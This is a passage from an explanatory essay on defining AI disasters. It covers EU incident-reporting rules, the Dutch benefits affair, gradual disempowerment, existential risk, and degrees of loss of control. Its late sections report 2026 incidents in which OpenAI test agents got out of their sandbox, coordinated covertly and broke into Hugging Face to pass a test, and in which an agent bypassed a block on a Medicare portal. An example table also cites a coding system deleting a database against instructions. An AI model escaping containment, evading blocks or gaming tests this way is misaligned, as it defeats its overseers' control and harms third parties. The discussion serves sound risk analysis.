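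These models have their own reporting rules. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems does not cover these models, and MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes a separate form for them. The Commission also published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists compounding or cascading effects among the features that can contribute to one.

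A signatory has two days to send a first report if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines seem to reflect how quickly the authorities may need to step in rather than how severe the harm is, since a disrupted power grid has to be reported sooner than a death.

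### When a violation of rights is severe

Discrimination is not one of the Code's four risks, although both the OECD and the EU treat violations of rights as serious harm. The argument for this is that a state or company can gravely wrong people without injuring them. If an algorithm causes officials to treat innocent people as criminals because of their nationality, that treatment is severe even if no one later falls ill. A threshold in dollars is an especially poor measure of such harm, because poor people have few dollars to lose.

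The usual example is the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare allowance by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with high scores by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found discriminatory in 2020. Parents who could not document part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

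In the OECD's terms this was a serious AI incident, made up of a long series of decisions. Whether it was a disaster is less clear. The Dutch state could afford to pay compensation and went on functioning. The parents could not cope using their own resources, and if what they had in common makes them a community, the affair arguably counts as a disaster.

The harm is also harder to attribute to the model than short accounts of the affair suggest. Officials singled out some groups of parents without using the model, and the demand for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the repayment rule probably caused most of the financial damage. The OECD and EU definitions still cover the case because they include harm that an AI system indirectly leads to.

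The affair lasted so long partly because the institutions that should have corrected it failed to do so for years. Several philosophers and AI researchers fear that AI itself could weaken such institutions and lead to the same failure on a much larger scale.

### Harm that builds up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive kind is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word catastrophe for "a single decisive event". The accumulative kind is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until something triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor.

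Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and governments busy with their own emergencies cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The blackout is the trigger, but she attributes the collapse to the years of damage before it.

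Bales sets out a similar idea as three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be a catastrophe. The second claim can be written as

harm from A and B together > harm from A alone + harm from B alone.

He believes this mainly because some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can protect themselves have less reason to fix the problem, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

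Some invented figures show how this connects with the OECD's definition. Suppose a society can spare 100 units of effort a year for emergencies, and each harm takes 30 units to put right. It can manage three harms at once, which need 90 units. Now suppose each harm also reduces the society's capacity by 10 units. Three harms still need 90, but only 70 are left, so the society can no longer cope, although it could easily have handled any one of them alone.

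Bales does not claim that this will happen, or even that it probably will. He deliberately leaves out ways AI could strengthen a society, and mentions only in passing that one harm might reduce another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. His argument gives good reason to investigate the model, which is all he intends, but he does not estimate the risk. Bales and Kasirzadeh are also mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, a far higher threshold than the OECD's, since a society could lose its capacity to cope for several years and then recover.

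### From lost jobs to a government that cannot be corrected

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to disaster that needs no blackout or other trigger. It starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. A government that relies on taxes from productive citizens has a reason to educate and listen to them.

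In one version of their argument, firms replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and households have less to spend. The government responds sensibly by taxing the profits from AI and paying people an income, which may even leave them richer than before. But the government then depends on AI companies for revenue, and citizens depend on the government for income. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their populations.

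The companies then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Governments automate their offices, police and armies, partly because rival states are doing the same. Each change weakens a way for people to object. A strike has little force when employers do not need the strikers, and a government with automated police need not fear that officers will refuse an order. People can still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft the laws and explain what they mean. If the payments later fall below what people need to live on, everyone may see what is wrong, but they will have lost most of the means of correcting it.

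*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter route, from displaced workers to people who cannot afford basic necessities, and recommends managing the spread of AI through society and ensuring that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about the second remedy, because state support makes citizens dependent in their chain. They describe fixing the economy through the state as shifting the burden, because it leaves people relying more heavily on the state's good behaviour.

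Two links in the chain are especially open to doubt. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed close to 60 per cent for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, a claim nobody can test yet. The political link is also weaker than the comparison with oil states suggests. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, and in many countries politicians compete hard for the votes of pensioners, who mostly do no paid work. However, Norway was a democracy with a working tax system before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, so neither example shows what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

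Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the societies in them slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have organised against new technologies before, and their resistance has changed how those technologies developed. This is a serious objection to any claim that the chain is the likely outcome, although Jedlička overstates it a little. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why checks and balances might fail. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and he does not conclude that resistance would make the transition safe.

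### Whether so wide a definition excludes anything

If lost jobs, disinformation, biased decisions and weaker elections can all contribute to a disaster, it is hard to name a harmful use of AI that could not. A definition that broad gives a government no way to set priorities. The accumulative version also provides no moment at which to act. Everyone notices an explosion, but each step in the chain from lost jobs to an unaccountable government looks like ordinary economic or political change, and a minister could not credibly call any one of them a disaster.

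The OECD defines an incident very broadly, but a disaster must also be serious and disrupt a community, so the charge that the definition excludes nothing is only partly fair. A faulty recommendation or a single case of copyright infringement would not qualify. A legislature could make the top level stricter by replacing "may test or exceed" with a condition that officials can check, such as whether the community had to ask for outside help. That would work for the town without electricity, but not for harms that build up across a whole country, which has no obvious outside source of help.

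For gradual harm, the usual recommendation is that governments watch for trends instead of waiting for an event. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring bodies that share data across sectors, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of popular content that people create. Incident reports alone would miss most of this, because no company has to report a slight fall in wages as a share of the economy.

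A government can't tell from a trend when to act unless someone has chosen a threshold in advance. If labour's share of GDP fell from 60 per cent to 50, Kulveit and colleagues could call it a warning, and an economist could call it a normal adjustment. Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of critical thresholds to other work and accepts that researchers don't yet know which early warning signs to trust. So the approach still needs the arbitrary numbers it seemed to avoid, although they would now measure a society's condition instead of counting its dead. Governments would also have to choose the numbers early, because the harm in these scenarios includes losing their ability to respond.

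## Reserving the term for losses that cannot be undone

The OECD's definition of a disaster covers both a town that recovers from a blackout within a month and a town that never recovers. Some philosophers and AI researchers think whether recovery is possible matters more than the number of deaths or the cost. After Chernobyl, the authorities could resettle people, treat the sick and pay for the damage over decades. After human extinction, nobody would be left to do any of this. People could also survive but permanently lose their influence over the future. On this view, the worst AI outcomes belong in a separate category because they cannot be undone.

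### What Bostrom and Ord mean by existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by whom they affect (one person, a local group or all of humanity) and whether the victims can recover. A risk is endurable if people could repair the damage or find ways to live with it, and terminal if it would kill or irreversibly cripple them. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

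Neither Chernobyl nor moderate climate change meets this standard. Bostrom lists Chernobyl among the kinds of disaster that people have learned to manage by trial and error, and moderate global warming among global but endurable risks. Even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be endurable for humanity, though terminal for many of its victims. He adds that an endurable risk can still be very serious.

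The definition needs the word "global" because every death is irreversible. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the loss of everyone might be a special case. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill another 80 million, making its death toll only 1 per cent higher. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because 80 million survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

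Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguishes between a world without people, a world where civilisation has permanently collapsed, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Gradual disempowerment could lead to such a dystopia without killing anyone.

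The difficult word in both definitions is "potential". In his 2013 paper, Bostrom includes among existential catastrophes a future in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible control over nature. A peaceful and healthy world that stayed slightly above today's level of technology for ever would therefore qualify, though few people who warn of an AI disaster have such a world in mind.

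Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is not completely clear what an existential catastrophe is. She discusses whether to judge a catastrophe by people's prospects at the time or by what happens later. Suppose a war leaves the survivors with a 1 in 100 chance of rebuilding, and they succeed. The war was an existential catastrophe if we judge it by their prospects the day after it ended, but not if we judge it by the outcome.

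### Three degrees of losing control

For AI, the question of permanence comes up most directly in definitions of loss of control. Under the EU's Code of Practice, people have lost control of a model when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down, so a brief lapse might count. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, requires "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to reconcile such definitions by distinguishing degrees of loss of control.

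The review covered 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. The review plotted these 12 on a graph by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and divided the graph into three degrees.

| Degree | Meaning | Example | Economic impact | Scenarios |
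|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | A coding system deletes a company's database after an instruction to change nothing | Below about $1.4bn | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, possible to contain at high cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems until people manage to take them offline | Above about $1.4bn, short of existential catastrophe | 8 |
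| Strict loss of control | Maximum severity, permanent | Human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

The lower threshold comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies identified the greatest threats to the country. According to Stix and colleagues, the assessment counted an earthquake or flood as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, but a cyberattack on data had to cause at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues used the $1 billion figure and adjusted it for inflation.

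That choice doesn't affect any of the 12 scenarios, because the least expensive would cost about $30 billion, but it does affect smaller events. An AI-driven cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of property would exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe, but judged by cost alone it would count only as a deviation here.

The upper line, $550 trillion, has a weaker basis. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature, so they drew the line for illustration only. In an extinction, $550 trillion would come to about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people, less than a hundredth of the official $13.2 million value of a statistical life. The total therefore does not include the value of the lives lost at anything near the official rate.

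A more serious problem is that the paper uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so its graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but permanent. The paper acknowledges that the two are not always equivalent and calls for a better method. But persistence is supposed to separate a bounded loss of control from a strict one, and the paper does not measure it independently. The graph also leaves out human disempowerment because it is highly uncertain, so every strict scenario shown involves extinction.

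The degrees are still useful because they distinguish a deleted database from the end of humanity, whereas the broad phrase "loss of control" covers both.

### Separate endpoints instead of one scale

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the idea of a single scale. They treat existential catastrophe as a family of three endpoints:

- human extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains;
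- irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation;
- permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of restoring it.

These endpoints can overlap and can occur in any order. A disaster that killed billions might leave survivors who could rebuild, while a large and prosperous population might be permanently disempowered. Anyone who cares mainly about what can be recovered would consider the second outcome worse, even though it involved fewer deaths.

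Each endpoint also needs its own evidence. To show that AI could cause extinction, someone has to explain why no dispersed group of people would survive, including groups that depend little on modern infrastructure. If a society has failed to recover after 50 years, Sienicki and Sienicki would report only "no recovery within 50 years". They would require a separate explanation of why recovery will remain impossible before calling the collapse irreversible. Bostrom similarly expects civilisation to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse, unless someone can explain why it would not.

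They express the total risk as a sum:

existential risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it ends in a permanent loss + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe.

"Catastrophe" here means a sudden or gradual disaster on the scale of civilisation, which people may or may not recover from. The paper gives no estimates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and 5 per cent of catastrophes would end in a permanent loss. The chance of permanent loss through catastrophe is then 0.5 per cent. If gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe adds another 1 per cent, the total chance of permanent loss is 1.5 per cent. Two-thirds of that risk involves no disaster that anyone would recognise, so a government that prepared only for disasters would miss most of it.

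The sum also shows that the share of catastrophes ending in permanent loss can be a misleading measure of danger. Suppose better safeguards halve the chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5, but prevent only catastrophes that people would have recovered from. That share then doubles from 5 per cent to 10, even though the overall chance of a permanent loss is still 0.5 per cent.

Disempowerment is the weakest of the three endpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but they do not claim they can measure it, and they accept that deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a moral judgement. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an automated government and still disagree about whether it had disempowered its citizens.

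### A formula for catastrophic performance

A researcher who wants to prove something about dangerous AI systems needs a mathematical definition of disaster. Theorists usually compare an AI system's results with the best possible results, which makes every imperfect system look like a failure, even one that does a lot of good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points.

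The baseline value is how well things would go, judged by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the AI system. Any outcome below it is harmful, even if the only damage is a vase knocked over by a robot. The orthogonal value is a second reference point, for judging how far below the baseline an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. It is the value of a world whose history has no connection with what the designer wants.

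They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. If a program filled the game world with blocks at random, it would destroy a city that a player had spent years building, but it would almost certainly not create anything the player especially hated. They worry about an AI system that pursues the wrong goal and destroys what people value as a side effect, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest. A malicious system could do worse. Formally, the orthogonal value is the expected value of a random history that is independent of the designer's preferences and that the shortest possible computer program can describe.

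Performance is then catastrophic to degree η (the Greek letter eta, a number between 0 and 1) if

performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

The formula requires only that the system do no better than the baseline when η = 0, but when η = 1 the system must wipe out the baseline's entire advantage over a world indifferent to human wishes. The formula makes sense only if the baseline has a higher value than that world.

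Suppose a city considers letting an AI system run its services. Its planners expect a value of 100 without the system and hope for 130 with it. A city arranged without regard to anyone's wishes would have a value of 20. If the planners set η at 0.5, the catastrophic threshold is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60.

| Expected value with the AI system | Share of the drop from 100 to 20 | Result at η = 0.5 |
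|---|---|---|
| 110 | None | Disappointing, but better than no system |
| 95 | 6% | Harmful, not catastrophic |
| 40 | 75% | Catastrophic |

Compared with the hoped-for 130, all three results would look like failures of different sizes. Using the worst possible result as the baseline would instead make losses look too minor. If a malicious system could bring the value down to −500, a fall from 100 to 40 would be only a tenth of the possible fall.

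The definition supplies a scale, but somebody still has to choose η, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3. The two reference values are also very hard to calculate outside a toy problem. Marklund and colleagues calculate them for a 48-by-48 grid in which some squares are better than others and human activity tends to move things towards the best one. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvement that people would go on to make. An AI system that froze the grid in its starting state would therefore lose 47 per cent of the baseline without destroying anything. Like Bostrom's definition, this one can treat lost progress as a very large loss.

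The formula does not require a loss to be permanent, however. It adds up value over time and gives less weight to later periods. In the grid example, each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so everything after the fiftieth step makes up about 0.5 per cent of the total weight. A terrible but temporary collapse could therefore count as catastrophic, while a permanent loss that began late would barely affect the total. A researcher could reduce this effect by discounting the future less.

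The formula also uses an average that the designer calculates before deployment. Suppose the city's system has a 99 per cent chance of reaching 130 and a 1 per cent chance of reducing the city to 20. The expected value is 128.9, so its performance is not catastrophic at any η, even though people who worry about existential risk want to prevent just such a 1 per cent chance of ruin. And because the values depend on the designer's preferences, a dictator's AI system could perform excellently while it disempowered everyone else. The definition lets theorists distinguish harmful systems from merely imperfect ones, as intended, but it would need further conditions to identify irreversible harm to humanity.

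### Learning from something that has never happened

Nobody could study human extinction afterwards, as investigators studied the Chernobyl accident, so critics can reasonably ask how anyone would find out that a claim about extinction was wrong. Bostrom agrees that existential risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors" and concludes that societies have to anticipate them and pay for prevention in advance. He adds that researchers can learn about some risks from milder versions, as when they use small meteor impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but that most of the serious risks have no precedent.

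Bostrom adds that a low estimate of risk may be less reassuring than it looks, because the analysis behind it could be flawed. Suppose experts calculate a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a crucial mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a 1 in a million chance of disaster, a thousand times the experts' figure. This is a good reason to distrust very small estimates, but the larger figure isn't trustworthy either, because both of the 1 in 1,000 figures are guesses.

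Sienicki and Sienicki's more practical answer is to break each path to extinction or disempowerment into steps and test those that can be tested. Researchers can find out whether a failure in one network spreads to others, or whether staff can still run a service when its AI system is switched off. Smaller accidents provide evidence about these steps, but much less about the last step, from a severe disaster to a permanent loss, which the whole concept depends on.

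### What a regulator could measure

Human extinction could not be reported to a regulator afterwards, as deaths from an explosion can, and it is hard to test a new model for its effect on humanity's long-term potential. The usual answer is for regulators to measure the conditions that would make such an outcome possible. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where a company deploys an AI system, what tools and resources the system can reach, and what it may do without approval. An inspector could check whether software that helps to run a power grid needs internet access, or whether it can change the grid's settings on its own.

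Those checks would be just as sensible against a bounded loss of control, so the strict category changes little about what an inspector would check. It does more to support the argument for acting before harm occurs. A fine or a claim for compensation deters a company because someone will be there to collect it. If a harm would leave no court or victim able to act, the law has to rely entirely on prevention. A government could accept that argument and still use 50 deaths, or any other countable harm, as the trigger for particular duties.

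### Whether smaller harms lose out

Critics also worry that a category defined by the end of humanity will make everything else look unimportant. *Dimensional Characterization* cites an argument that resources should address nearer, more limited AI systems before a hypothetical superintelligence. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, raises a moral version of the objection, arguing that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition of existential risk because those who commit it try to permanently remove some ways of being human. In 2002, though, Bostrom classed genocide as a local terminal risk, one step below existential.

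Bostrom gives the critics some reason for concern. He estimates that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. On that arithmetic, preventing almost any ordinary harm would be a lower priority for money and attention. He replies that preventing existential catastrophe is a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and that there are other moral aims. That reply is hard to reconcile with his numbers unless one also questions the assumptions behind them, chiefly that a possible life a million years from now counts as much as a life today. Someone can reject that assumption and still think extinction is worse than a disaster people recover from, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

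In practice the two concerns overlap more than the arithmetic suggests. Stix and colleagues found twice as many concrete scenarios of bounded loss of control as of extinction. They set deviations aside in the rest of their analysis, but suggest that some may be early warnings of worse failures. If so, a regulator that ignored a deleted database because the harm was small would lose some of the little evidence there is.

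## Applying the definitions to real events

The easiest way to compare these definitions is to apply them to the same events. Chernobyl and climate change are included because people often compare AI with them. The NotPetya attack of 2017 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 show how much damage computer failures can do without AI. In three other incidents, all reported in 2026, AI systems broke into other people's computers or helped a thief to do so.

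Every definition of an AI disaster requires an AI system to have helped cause the harm, and that requirement alone would exclude four of the seven cases. We learn more by asking first whether each event did enough harm to qualify if AI had caused it, and then how anyone would establish the cause.

### Two computer failures without AI

In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. NotPetya scrambled the data on infected computers beyond recovery and spread within hours to companies around the world that did business in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping line, had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. NotPetya also took down the radiation monitoring computers at Chernobyl, so staff took measurements by hand. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance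 of AI puts the total damage at $10 billion and considers NotPetya potentially the costliest cyberattack in history. The figure is a rough estimate from a White House assessment. Halstead adds that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The CrowdStrike outage began by accident on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American security company, released a faulty update to a program that runs on its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of the affected systems were back online. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding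 Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

### Three incidents that involved AI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, so each could carry out a long series of actions on a computer without waiting for instructions. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another, but they got past both restrictions. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for ways to pass the test.

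Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents were communicating through an unsanctioned message board.

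The harm was modest for an operation of that size. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained "limited private data" and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own products or customer data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

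The Australian case began earlier but became public later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching health spending when it was blocked from some information on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent worked around the block, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was slightly more cautious, saying he believed nobody's personal information had been exposed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*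 (2026). A forensic investigation was still under way.

Much less is public about the thefts from South Korean bank customers. A hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of customers, and then used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to look for buyers. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* attributes this account to CrowdStrike, the company behind the 2024 outage. The account describes stolen data but gives no figure for stolen money.

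### The verdicts

The table classifies all seven events by their harm alone, as if AI had caused them. The harm threshold comes from the three state laws, and harm counts as permanent if humanity as a whole lost its future prospects.

| Event | Main harm | More than 50 casualties or $1bn in property damage, in one incident | Disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope | Permanent loss for humanity |
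|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 30 early deaths, 134 cases of radiation syndrome, mass resettlement | Yes, through injuries and lost property | Yes; the cost took over a fifth of Belarus's budget in 1991 | No |
| Climate change | A projected 250,000 extra deaths a year in 2030–2050 | No, because it is not a single incident | Yes, for many communities | No, if warming stays moderate |
| NotPetya | About $10bn | Probably, if destroyed data counts as property | Arguably in Ukraine | No; companies rebuilt their systems |
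| CrowdStrike outage | $5.4bn for large US companies | Doubtful, because most of the loss was lost business | Probably not; most services recovered within days | No |
| Hugging Face | Limited private data and credentials | No | No; the company contained it | No |
| Medicare portal | Non-public files, no known patient records | No | No | No |
| South Korean banks | Data on tens of thousands of customers | No known deaths or comparable damage | No sign of it | No |

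Chernobyl meets the state threshold more easily through injuries than through deaths. The 30 early deaths are too few, but the 134 people with radiation syndrome were seriously injured on any reasonable reading. OpenAI's threshold of thousands dead or gravely injured is much harder to reach. Chernobyl would qualify under OpenAI's definition only through its cost or through cancer deaths that nobody can observe.

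Climate change fails the state test only because it is not a single event. Its projected deaths in one year are 5,000 times the threshold. The OECD definition avoids this problem by including a "series of events". A single heatwave might pass both tests if researchers could show how many of the deaths were due to warming.

Whether the state laws would cover the two computer failures depends on what counts as property. The laws refer to damage to property or loss of it, and NotPetya destroyed data that companies owned. The CrowdStrike update left the computers intact, so most of the $5.4 billion was lost revenue for airlines and other companies. A court could decide that lost revenue is not damage to property. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to "economic damage", which would avoid that argument. Its wording is probably better for a law meant to cover a long failure of payment systems or air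 traffic control.

NotPetya also shows a gap in the causes that the state laws cover. If the Russian officers had used a frontier model to write the software and stayed in charge of the attack, the attack would fall outside the laws' definition, because people would have overseen it and software is not on the laws' list of weapons. This is true even though NotPetya cost ten times the financial threshold. The OECD's definition would include the attack because it covers indirect harm.

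Neither OpenAI incident comes near a disaster. If Hugging Face had spent $10 million on repairs (an invented figure), that would be one per cent of the state threshold. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, labels the break-in an "AI incident", the lowest of the OECD's three levels of harm. An AI system generated the label, and the OECD does not present it as its official view, but the label fits the definition well. By cost alone, the break-in would also be a deviation on Stix and colleagues' loss-of-control scale.

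The test of permanence gives the same result in every row, so it doesn't help rank these events. Some of the harm was still permanent. Maersk had its computers working within weeks, but nobody can make the South Korean customers' data secret again. Bostrom's definition excludes such losses because they are not global. People who worry about permanent loss are more interested in what the Hugging Face break-in suggests about later systems. One of the break-in's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

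### How much of the harm was due to AI

An event that does enough harm to qualify is still not an AI disaster if AI played too small a part. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Hoffmann traces the "chain of harm" from the use of an AI system to the injury or loss, and requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link can take several forms, including misuse, where a user intends harm and the developer does not, and AI failure, where the system errs or malfunctions without anyone wanting the result. The South Korean thefts look like misuse, and the two OpenAI incidents look like failures.

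How strong the link has to be depends on the definition. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a model to be the direct cause, whereas California requires only a material contribution. To apply either standard, an investigator has to estimate what would have happened without the AI:

harm added by AI = harm that occurred − harm that would have occurred without AI.

Suppose the South Korean hacker stole the data of 40,000 people and could have stolen the data of only 10,000 with ordinary tools. AI then added 30,000 victims, or three-quarters of the total. These numbers are invented, because CrowdStrike found only that there were tens of thousands of victims. The model's contribution was clearly material in this example, though it was not the sole cause, because a person chose the targets and some of the theft would have happened anyway.

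The calculation becomes harder when a criminal can choose among models. If the hacker could have reached 38,000 victims with a competing model, taking away the model he used would have spared only 2,000. Every developer could correctly say the same about its own model, even though AI as a whole added 30,000 victims. A test that measures only the difference one model made will therefore understate the harm when there are good substitutes. California's exclusion for public information avoids part of this problem, because it concerns information available from sources other than a frontier model.

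The Hugging Face case is much simpler to imagine without AI. No person was trying to break in, so without the agents there would have been no attack. But the model was not the only cause. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. The agents also relied on credentials that other people had left exposed online. The same model could have been nearly harmless in a different setup, so attributing the whole break-in to "the AI" leaves out the decisions of the people who ran it.

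OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones that "no human directed". That is relevant to whether anyone intended a crime, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The lack of human direction is a much weaker excuse for negligence. OpenAI built the models, ran them and chose the safeguards, so in Hoffmann's terms it was the developer, deployer and user. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In the South Korean case, most of the responsibility belongs to the hacker. How much the developers share depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented, and too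 little information is public to determine that.

Some attacks fall between these cases because a person gives the orders but the AI system does most of the work. In 2025, Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code for a largely automated espionage campaign. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes how independent security researchers disputed the claim that the attack was unprecedented. Even if everyone accepted Anthropic's percentages, lawyers could disagree about whether a few decisions amount to meaningful human oversight. Under California's law, the answer could determine whether a billion-dollar attack counted.

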